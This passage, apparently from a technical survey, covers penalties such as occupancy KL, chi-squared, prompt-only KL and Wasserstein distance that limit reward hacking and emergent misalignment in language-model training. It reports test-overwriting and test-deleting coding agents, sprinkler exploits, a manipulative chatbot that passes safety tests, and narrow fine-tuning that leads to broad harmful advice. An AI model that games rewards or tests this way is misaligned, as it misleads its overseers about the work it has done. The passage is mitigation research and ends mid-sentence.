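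*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example above, this bound raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to about 0.46 standard deviations.

### Why a penalty on actions has no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for any penalty on action distributions based on an f-divergence, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference on the penalized objective but worse on the true reward. An f-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, averages a function of the probability ratio. The result also holds when the penalty is any increasing function of the time-averaged divergence.

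The environment in the proof has four states. Two of them make the true and proxy rewards positively correlated, and the reference and hacking policies behave identically there. The third state is good, with a true reward of 1, and the fourth is bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy reverses these two values. At each step in the good state, the reference policy moves to the bad state with probability 1 − γ and can never return. The hacking policy doubles this probability.

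With γ = 0.999, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the KL divergence is about 0.0004 nats per step in the good state. But in episodes that start in the good state, the bad state's share of discounted time rises from about 50% to 67%. As γ approaches 1, the divergence per step shrinks toward zero, but the 67% hardly changes. So for some γ, the penalty is smaller than the gain in proxy reward.

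This argument depends on averaging over time. If we instead add up the discounted KL in the same episodes, the total is about 0.13 nats however close γ is to 1, so a penalty on the total would not vanish.

A limit on total KL also limits changes in the visited states, because the KL divergence between two occupancy measures is never larger than the total KL. An occupancy measure is the distribution of the state and action at a random moment in an episode. That state and action are part of the history up to that moment, and discarding the rest of the history cannot increase the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits changes in the share of time spent in any set of states, just as it limits changes in the probability of an event.

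### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

Computing an action-distribution divergence is easy, because both policies output their action probabilities. Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a policy in a complex simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the two measures with a second neural network, called a discriminator. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

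1. Run the trained policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions that each visits.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each state and action. The best possible discriminator outputs ln(μ_π/μ_ref), so its output for a state visited 4 times as often as under the reference would be 1.4.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward. For KL, the penalty is proportional to the discriminator's output. For chi-squared, it is proportional to the exponential of the output.
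4. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted reward.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states many steps later. The exponential in the penalty can become extremely large, and training stopped with numerical errors unless the penalty was clipped.

The estimate can also be too low. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original implementation updates the discriminator too few times per round, so in some tasks the trained policies still visited states the reference had never reached. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits.

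### Results on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on insulin control, traffic and three other tasks. In the pandemic simulation, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political consequences. In a small gridworld, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but gets a high proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In a chat task, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model learns from a small reward model, and a much larger reward model supplies the true reward.

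The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better. The occupancy columns use states and actions together.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
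| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action KL | 16.94 | not run |

In the glucose task, a KL penalty on actions stopped the reward hacking but did not improve on the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward, and a KL penalty on occupancy closed 81%. A chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8, no better than the KL penalty on actions. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from comparing visited states rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared.

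On the pandemic task, action KL again did no better than the reference. KL on states alone gave the best result, −10.24, but closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and the policy trained on the true reward.

Action KL did much better on traffic, where it closed 70% of the gap and occupancy chi-squared closed 84%. It also beat the reference at every coefficient tried from 0.00025 to 0.01. The state-only chi-squared penalty scored −2.18, far worse than action KL. Action KL probably worked well here because human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the exploit requires a long series of improbable actions.

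In the chat task, the medians for KL and chi-squared were close. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw said the usual KL penalty "seems to work okay", but it was less reliable than chi-squared. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's answers with the reference model's, the chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs. The KL models won 12% to 54%, because the model in one run hacked the reward.

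These figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, where a developer could not choose the coefficient by its true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead chose their own method's settings by its worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

### How much of the failure comes from averaging over time

The insulin controller's change looked small because the KL divergence was averaged over steps. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, and a developer who saw 10 nats would not assume that the two controllers behaved alike. In the simplified model, shifting the total dose by m standard deviations of its ordinary variation requires at least m²/2 nats of total KL. Limiting total KL to 0.5 nats would therefore keep the shift within one standard deviation, no matter how many doses the policy spread it over.

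But averaging cannot explain why the action KL penalty brought no improvement in glucose control. With the discount factor γ fixed at 0.99, the discounted total is always 100 times the average, so penalizing the total is the same as penalizing the average with a different coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for action KL, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and none improved on the reference policy.

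The second cause is that total KL depends on how improbable the actions are, not on their effects. Suppose one policy lowers every dose by 14% of a standard deviation, while another alternately lowers and raises doses by the same amount. Both have a total KL of about 10 nats after 1,000 doses. The first leaves the patient short of insulin, but the second gives the same total insulin as the reference and would barely change glucose. A KL limit strict enough to stop the first policy also stops the second, along with many useful adjustments. An occupancy penalty on glucose levels would be much larger for the first policy than for the second.

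A limit on total KL can also fail to prevent a change in a single decisive action. If the reference skips an important dose in one episode out of ten, always skipping it adds only 2.3 nats of KL. The occupancy KL would be no larger, so limiting it instead would not fix this.

The way the trainer applied the penalty may have contributed too. Laidlaw and colleagues describe action penalties as a term in PPO's loss, which pulls the policy toward the reference in the states it has already reached but doesn't train it to avoid states where it will later depart from the reference. The occupancy penalty does train it to avoid those states, because it is part of the reward. Testing action KL as part of the reward would show how much this matters.

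### What chi-squared adds and what it costs

Chi-squared divergence made the most difference in the gridworld, where it raised the score from about 7 to 9.17, and it made the chat results more consistent. A policy that drops half of the reference's responses has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1. If those values were the limits, a policy could raise a one-in-a-million event to about 7% of responses under the KL limit, but only to 0.1% under the chi-squared limit.

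The chat comparison probably makes KL look weaker than it is, because it used GRPO's expression for the KL penalty. That expression's pull toward the reference model levels off for responses that have become much more probable, while the chi-squared term's pull keeps growing. This difference may partly explain the single hacked run.

A separate argument for chi-squared is based on the limited data used to train a reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studied training on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference policy. A reward model learns little about responses that rarely appear in this set, and the chi-squared divergence measures how much of the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

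Their method changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO scores a response by β·ln(π/π_ref). The new method, χPO, uses

β · ( π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) )

The added ratio corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm, which corresponds to KL, is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation.

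If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as probable as it is under the reference model. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21. Doubling R squares the first limit and about doubles the second.

Huang and colleagues proved that χPO needs only enough comparisons to cover the policy one hopes to match. DPO, by contrast, can need enough to cover every policy the model could represent. The χPO guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, and the number of comparisons it requires grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

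The chi-squared divergence is so strict that the bound on true reward is of little use for language models at ordinary KL budgets. This divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a total KL of 10 nats means a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. With r = 0.8, the proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in true reward. If the proxy reward rises by a more plausible 2 standard deviations, the bound guarantees improvement only when the chi-squared divergence is below about 11, which requires a total KL under 2.5 nats. The chat results are evidence that a chi-squared penalty can work well in practice, but the theorem does not explain why it would at larger KL budgets.

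### When the reference policy is far from a good one

Any penalty on distance from a reference also discourages improvements that require very different behavior. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often this makes occupancy penalties fail. In four gridworlds, they checked whether any penalty coefficient would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe but mediocre reference and a policy that had learned to hack.

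Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 1, the good policy 3 and the hacking policy 11, and the good and hacking policies have occupancy divergences of 4 and 6 from the reference. The good policy beats the reference only if the coefficient is below 2/4, or 0.5, and beats the hacking policy only if the coefficient is above 8/2, or 4, so no coefficient makes the good policy the best of the three.

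They repeated the check with KL and with the square root of chi-squared, for two ways of deriving a policy from the learned values. In one gridworld, no coefficient worked in any of ten runs. In a tomato-watering task, some coefficient worked in at most 30% of runs, and in the other two gridworlds the share varied from 0% to 100%. The check compares only three fixed policies, so training with the penalty might still find a fourth policy that is both safe and better than the reference.

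The choice of reference may explain why occupancy chi-squared did so well on the tomato task of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their reference policy was trained on the true reward and took a random action 10% of the time, so it was already close to a good policy. Opryshko and colleagues instead used a policy from early in training on a version of the task without the exploit.

Their own method needs no reference policy, but it does need some initial data without hacking. It predicts how the policy would change if it learned from a new experience, and discards the experience if the changed policy scores lower under its current estimate of reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also addresses the lack of a good reference. Its method collects preferences between the behavior of the trained policy and that of a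 mediocre reference, and uses them to correct the proxy reward.

### From single replies to agents that use tools

Replacing action KL with occupancy KL changes nothing for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. If the whole response counts as one action, the only state is the prompt, and both policies receive the same prompts. If each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of the per-token KLs, not their average, so a developer who already penalizes total KL gains nothing from the switch.

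They expect the two KLs to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether this happens depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool's output, the KLs are still equal, because each transcript records only one history and the tools' own randomness cancels out of the probability ratio. The KLs can differ if the state describes something outside the transcript, such as the files on a computer, since many different transcripts can produce the same files.

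Suppose a trained coding agent words its notes and commands differently from the reference model but leaves the same final files. The KL might be 40 nats when measured on tokens, but it is zero when measured on the files. If the agent also deletes a failing test in every run, and the reference does so once in 1,000 runs, the KL on the files is at least 6.9 nats. A budget of 3 nats on the files would therefore allow the new wording but rule out always deleting the test. A token budget large enough for the new wording would also allow the deletion. Neither budget would prevent the deletion if the reference already deleted the test often.

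Designers also have to decide how much detail the state includes. If it contains every byte on the disk, almost no two runs end in the same state. A discriminator could then tell the policies apart by trivial differences, and the penalty would block harmless changes again. If the state omits something important, such as the emails an agent has sent, the penalty cannot restrain that part of the agent's behavior.

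The original experiments and those of Liu, Sun and Zheng used the same five tasks, none of which involves a language model acting over several turns. Two other papers provide suitable test cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures exploits by language models in multi-step work with tools, such as processing data and reconstructing file sets. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) studies research agents whose searches influence the sources used to compute their reward. The state would have to include which sources such an agent consulted, because a penalty on the final report alone could miss a change in how the agent obtained its reward.

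## Experiments in which KL predicted or limited behavioral change

In several experiments, KL has tracked changes in behavior well. KL penalties have sometimes prevented harmful changes, as in all but one of Laidlaw and colleagues' chat runs. How well KL predicts or limits unwanted changes depends largely on which prompts and tokens it is computed on, and on whether the changes affect many kinds of answers or only a few.

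### True reward as a function of KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far one can optimize a language model against a reward model before the quality of its responses falls. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

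They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the KL from the starting model grew. If d is the square root of the KL, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

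Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is not the penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value, where the KL is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

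Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. A developer who keeps the same method and reward model could therefore use earlier runs to choose a KL limit that stops training near the highest gold score.

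The pattern also holds for DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, though a quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well. The curves are less useful for estimating how much preference data a developer needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

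The gold score is an average, so rare harm would barely change it. If one response in 1,000 became worse by 3 standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations.

### Why best-of-n needs less KL than reinforcement learning

The KL of best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Suppose that no two responses have the same proxy score, and let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the response becomes n·u^(n−1) times as probable as under the reference. The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over winning responses. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, which gives

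KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a KL of about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. These are upper limits, because the KL is smaller when responses can tie.

Like a quantilizer, best-of-n caps the probability ratio, here at n. With n = 1,000, an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model can rise to at most one in a million. A KL budget of 5.9 nats alone would allow the same event in about 31% of responses. The low KL is therefore only part of the reason best-of-n is conservative.

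Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n sampling for similar gains. Best-of-n always samples from the starting model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, and without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

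Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways that raise its KL without affecting either reward score, such as by switching to British spelling. They also noted that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially while KL stayed small.

Runs with different KL penalty coefficients had the same gold score at the same KL, so adding the penalty acted much like ending training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened its gap from the gold score. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth of the KL, even without an explicit penalty.

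### Predicting the loss of earlier abilities

Training a model on a new task can damage its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL measured on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, even though the measurement uses no prompts from earlier tasks.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct was trained on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model was trained to pick up a can. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For the language models, forgetting was measured by the drop in scores on six benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, resistance to common misconceptions, instruction following and programming. At the same performance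 on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept more of their earlier abilities. The difference was largest for math, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task they could run many times. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They first trained the network on both this task and clothing recognition, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

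For each measure of change, the table shows the fraction of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | R² on the digit task |
|---|---|
| KL averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
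| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The best predictor was KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the direction of the usual penalty, but the usual direction did almost as well. KL(π_ref ‖ π) had an R² of 0.96 on the digit task and 0.71 for the language models. Lambert quotes the 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the digit task.

A further test supports the idea that KL matters more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labeling of the digits was closest in KL to the original network. This labeling drops the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities the network gave to the right ones. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a model trained to imitate the outputs of a GRPO-trained model forgot no more than the GRPO-trained model did.

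Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it trains on responses that the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry task. At the same accuracy, the two that used the model's own responses had a smaller KL than the two that used outside responses, whether or not the algorithm also learned from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always earn the reward. If the reward has a loophole, that policy still produces exploits and honest solutions in the same proportion as the original model. Wong and colleagues' coding runs did not preserve that proportion.

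The six benchmarks measure the loss of abilities and provide little evidence about new habits. A model could keep all its scores while learning to overwrite tests or flatter users, much as Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbot kept its scores on standard safety tests. A small KL may therefore predict that a model has kept its abilities without showing that it remains trustworthy.

Later studies found a weaker link between KL and forgetting:

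- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. It estimated the KL from 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the difference.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship while teaching models new facts. On one dataset, a higher KL came with more forgetting. On another, models with a higher KL often forgot less about following instructions. Each correlation used only six models, too few to settle the question.

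Measuring KL on prompts from the earlier task gives an actual guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind:

Change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · KL_token / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the number of tokens in a response, and KL_token is the average KL per token on the old task. The bound is Pinsker's inequality applied to rewards, so a total KL of 0.02 nats limits the change in average reward to 10% of the reward's range. KL measured on the new task's prompts does not guarantee such a limit on the old task. According to *RL Forgets!*, limiting KL on the new prompts can prevent forgetting only if they are similar enough to the old ones.

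### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behavior caused by narrow training. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start suggesting self-harm in response to everyday questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies that let customers fine-tune their models could prevent this with a KL penalty.

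Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, each with 5,400 training examples. They computed the KL penalty between the trained model and the original on these examples, not on the general questions they later used to test for broad misalignment. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to 24 general questions and to held-out questions from each training domain. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful when the penalty coefficient was 0.1.

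| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment and made answers to the general questions much more coherent. But the models also learned less from the training data, and harmful answers in the training domain fell by 31% to 62%. Harmful answers such as bad medical advice are a test of whether, under the penalty, a customer could still teach a model a narrow behavior that differs from its usual one. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off. Each result comes from a single run.

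With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, broad misalignment almost vanished in all four domains, but so did most of the narrow behavior. A weaker penalty sometimes gave a better trade-off. On the medical data, a coefficient of 0.03 cut broad misalignment by about half without reducing narrow learning. On the legal data, it cut broad misalignment by only about a quarter.

Kaczér and colleagues also measured the KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks. In a synthetic arithmetic task, the operators had changed meanings, so that "4 + 2" might mean 4 × 2. Without the penalty, the model learned to answer 30% to 38% of the questions correctly. With it, the model answered at most 1% correctly, although it had no trouble when the operators kept their usual meanings. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the penalty did not lower the score, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6%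 without it.

The arithmetic failure is larger than expected from the coefficient alone. Suppose the original model gives a required token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the training loss averages the KL penalty and the ordinary loss in the same way. At a coefficient of 0.1, the two terms would balance when the token's probability reached almost 90%. Answers with several such tokens would be less reliable, but the model should still have learned part of the task. The short training run, or a difference in how the code averaged the two terms, may explain the rest of the failure.

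In a reinforcement learning test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school math problems. The test bears on whether a penalty can be strong enough to stop an exploit without also stopping legitimate learning.

| KL coefficient β | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% |

The untrained model scored 66.3%, so the trained model kept most of the improvement at β = 0.1, about half at β = 0.3, and none at β = 1.0. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, a nominal β of about 0.15 would have offset the exploit's advantage over a policy that solved 35% of the problems. The two experiments used different models, tasks and rewards, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that β = 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 used in the coding runs, need not prevent honest learning.

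Other methods reduced broad misalignment with less effect on narrow learning. The most successful one that Kaczér and colleagues tested was adding ordinary, harmless examples to the training data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% more data in this way reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, and the models learned the narrow behavior as well as before. Their answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty but more coherent than with no defense.

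Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead penalized changes in a small set of internal features that they had found to control misaligned behavior. At one penalty strength, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average across six training domains, while the narrow behavior being trained fell by only 4%. They report a better trade-off than a KL penalty gave. But after longer training, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. KL penalties may have a similar weakness. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

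### A penalty on the prompt alone

A KL penalty normally applies only to the tokens the model writes, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) applies it only to the prompt.

A language model computes a next-token distribution at every position, including those within the prompt. Software usually ignores the predictions within the prompt because the user has already supplied those tokens. The new method adds the KL between these predictions and the reference model's to the training loss. For example, if the prompt begins "Write a function that", the method penalizes the trained model for predicting the next word differently from the reference model. It does not penalize changes in the response.

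In three reward-hacking tasks of different sizes, standard training produced hack rates of up to 100%. With the prompt penalty and the same rewards and environments, hack rates stayed below 3%, and true accuracy was as good or better.

The bound on event probabilities does not imply this result, because two models could predict every word of a prompt identically, for a prompt KL of zero, and still respond in completely different ways. The method must instead work through the network itself. When a model writes a response, it uses internal activations that it computed while reading the prompt. Penalizing changes in the prompt predictions discourages changes in those activations, which may keep the model from learning to treat a problem as something to exploit.

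Two experiments in the paper support this explanation. One used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations. Steering on the prompt tokens gave a better tradeoff between reward hacking and accuracy than steering on the response tokens. The other swapped prompt activations between models, which could transfer reward hacking to a model or reduce it, depending on the swap.

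The protection might still weaken with longer training. Different internal activations can produce the same predictions about the prompt, so a model could learn to represent the task differently with little penalty. Misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, which shows that training can get around a limit on part of a network.

A prompt penalty also avoids one drawback of penalizing the response. An ordinary KL penalty pulls a policy back toward the reference model's mixture of rewarded answers, including its exploits. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made exploits rarer than this mixture would imply. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty would help only if the reference's mixture were better than the one training would otherwise produce.

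### Broad changes, narrow changes and the choice of prompts

Forgetting and emergent misalignment both affect a model's answers to many unrelated prompts. Weight changes with such broad effects probably also alter its answers to the training prompts, which may be why KL on those prompts was informative. This link depends on how networks generalize, and it can fail when answers to the training prompts reveal little about the behavior of interest.

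Subliminal learning is an extreme example of training on one kind of data changing behavior on another. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers gave harmful answers 29.6% of the time, though the numbers contained no visible trace of the instruction. A KL penalty on this data would compare two distributions over numbers, while the harm appears in ordinary conversation. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead penalized movement in one direction that they had linked to the trait. Harmful answers fell to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that weakens over time, and examines how its timing and strength affect the balance between learning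 the task and suppressing the trait.

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty reduced the increase in harmful answers but did not eliminate it. The original model gave harmful answers to 0.08% of the general questions. After training on legal advice, the rate was 25.3% without the penalty and 2.2% with it. The rate with the penalty was about 28 times the original, although the original rate is too low for this ratio to be precise. By the bound on event probabilities, an increase to 2.2% requires a KL of only about 0.05 nats on those questions, while an increase to 25.3% requires about 1.2 nats.

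A narrow change in behavior may not show up in the KL unless it is measured on prompts that trigger the change. If a chatbot manipulates only users who seem gullible, its KL on math problems or general questions could be zero. Reward hacking also depends on a particular loophole, but an exploit such as overwriting the tests changes the model's behavior on the training prompts. This may help explain why a KL penalty on those prompts was effective.

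A developer can also measure KL on prompts that represent the behavior they want to preserve. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while penalizing KL on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The penalty did not apply to the medical data, so the model was freer to learn to give bad medical advice. This method gave a better trade-off between learning the bad advice and preserving general alignment than adding the same examples to the training data, though a stronger penalty still reduced how much of the bad advice the model learned.

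A commenter on their post found the size of this advantage surprising, because penalizing KL on a model's own answers should resemble training on more of those answers. Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding harmless prompts with answers the original model had written. Broad misalignment fell by about three quarters or more, with no loss of narrow learning. The source of the added answers may therefore explain part of the difference between the two methods. The KL penalty also provides more information per example, because it compares the whole next-token distribution at each position, not just the token in the example.

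The choice of prompts mattered more in Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment. They trained the small model Gemma-2b-it on problems about greatest common divisors. In some, users proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too, even on questions about capital cities and medicine. A KL penalty on examples that corrected users' mistakes about capital cities gave promising results overall, although they varied widely between runs. But of the kinds of examples they tried, only those about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to such problems. To protect a behavior this way, a developer has to suspect in advance that it might change and find prompts close enough to it.

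## A distance that counts how similar tokens are in meaning

Suppose a model has to name what it sees in a picture of a small cat. The reference model usually outputs "cat", one trained policy outputs "kitten", and another outputs "table". *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for an alternative to the KL penalty. Most people would consider the first policy much closer to the reference, but KL depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not their meanings. If the reference gives "kitten" and "table" the same probability, both policies have the same KL divergence from it. Chi-squared divergence and the other f-divergences have the same limitation.

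In practice, a good reference model would give "kitten" a much higher probability than "table" when the subject is a cat. If these probabilities were 5% and 1 in 100,000, a model that always said "kitten" would have a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the reference, and one that always said "table" would have 11.5. KL therefore reflects meaning indirectly, through the reference's probabilities. It works badly when a harmless substitute is improbable, such as British spelling when the reference writes American English, or when a harmful one is probable, such as agreeing with a patient's wrong claim.

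### Moving probability at a cost

Na and colleagues replace KL with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move between tokens to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest possible sum of each amount of probability moved times the distance between the two tokens. For example, the distance might be 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten", and 1 between "table" and either animal.

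| Token | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| kitten | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| table | 10% | 10% | 60% |

Both policies have a KL divergence of 0.78 nats from the reference. Turning the reference into policy A means moving 0.5 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten", for a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For policy B, the same amount has to move to "table", and the distance is 0.5. In general,

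W(π, π_ref) = min over P of Σ_{i,j} P_ij · C_ij

Here C_ij is the penalty for moving probability between tokens i and j, and P_ij is the amount moved. The amounts P_ij for each token i must add up to its probability under the policy, and the amounts for each token j must add up to its probability under the reference.

Na and colleagues set the cost for two tokens to the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the reference model represents them. These costs stay fixed during training. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that what counts as a small change depends on the chosen costs.

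The Wasserstein distance lacks KL's main protection, which is that raising an output's probability uses more of the budget when the output is improbable under the reference model. Raising "table" from one in a billion to 5%, with the added probability taken from "cat", adds 0.05 to the Wasserstein distance, the same as raising it from 10% to 15%. The first change requires at least 0.84 nats of KL and the second only about 0.01. If any two different tokens are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, which Cohen and colleagues rejected for the same weakness.

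### From a distance to a penalty on each token

Finding the cheapest rearrangement over a whole vocabulary at every position would take too long. Na and colleagues therefore subtract an entropy term, which favors spreading the moved probability over many pairs of tokens and makes the problem easier to solve:

min over P of Σ_{i,j} P_ij · C_ij − H(P)/λ

H(P) is the entropy of the rearrangement. The larger λ is, the closer the result comes to the true Wasserstein distance, and Na and colleagues used λ = 100. The solution always has the form P_ij = u_i · exp(−λC_ij) · v_j, so the software only has to find one number u and one number v for each token. It does this with the Sinkhorn iteration:

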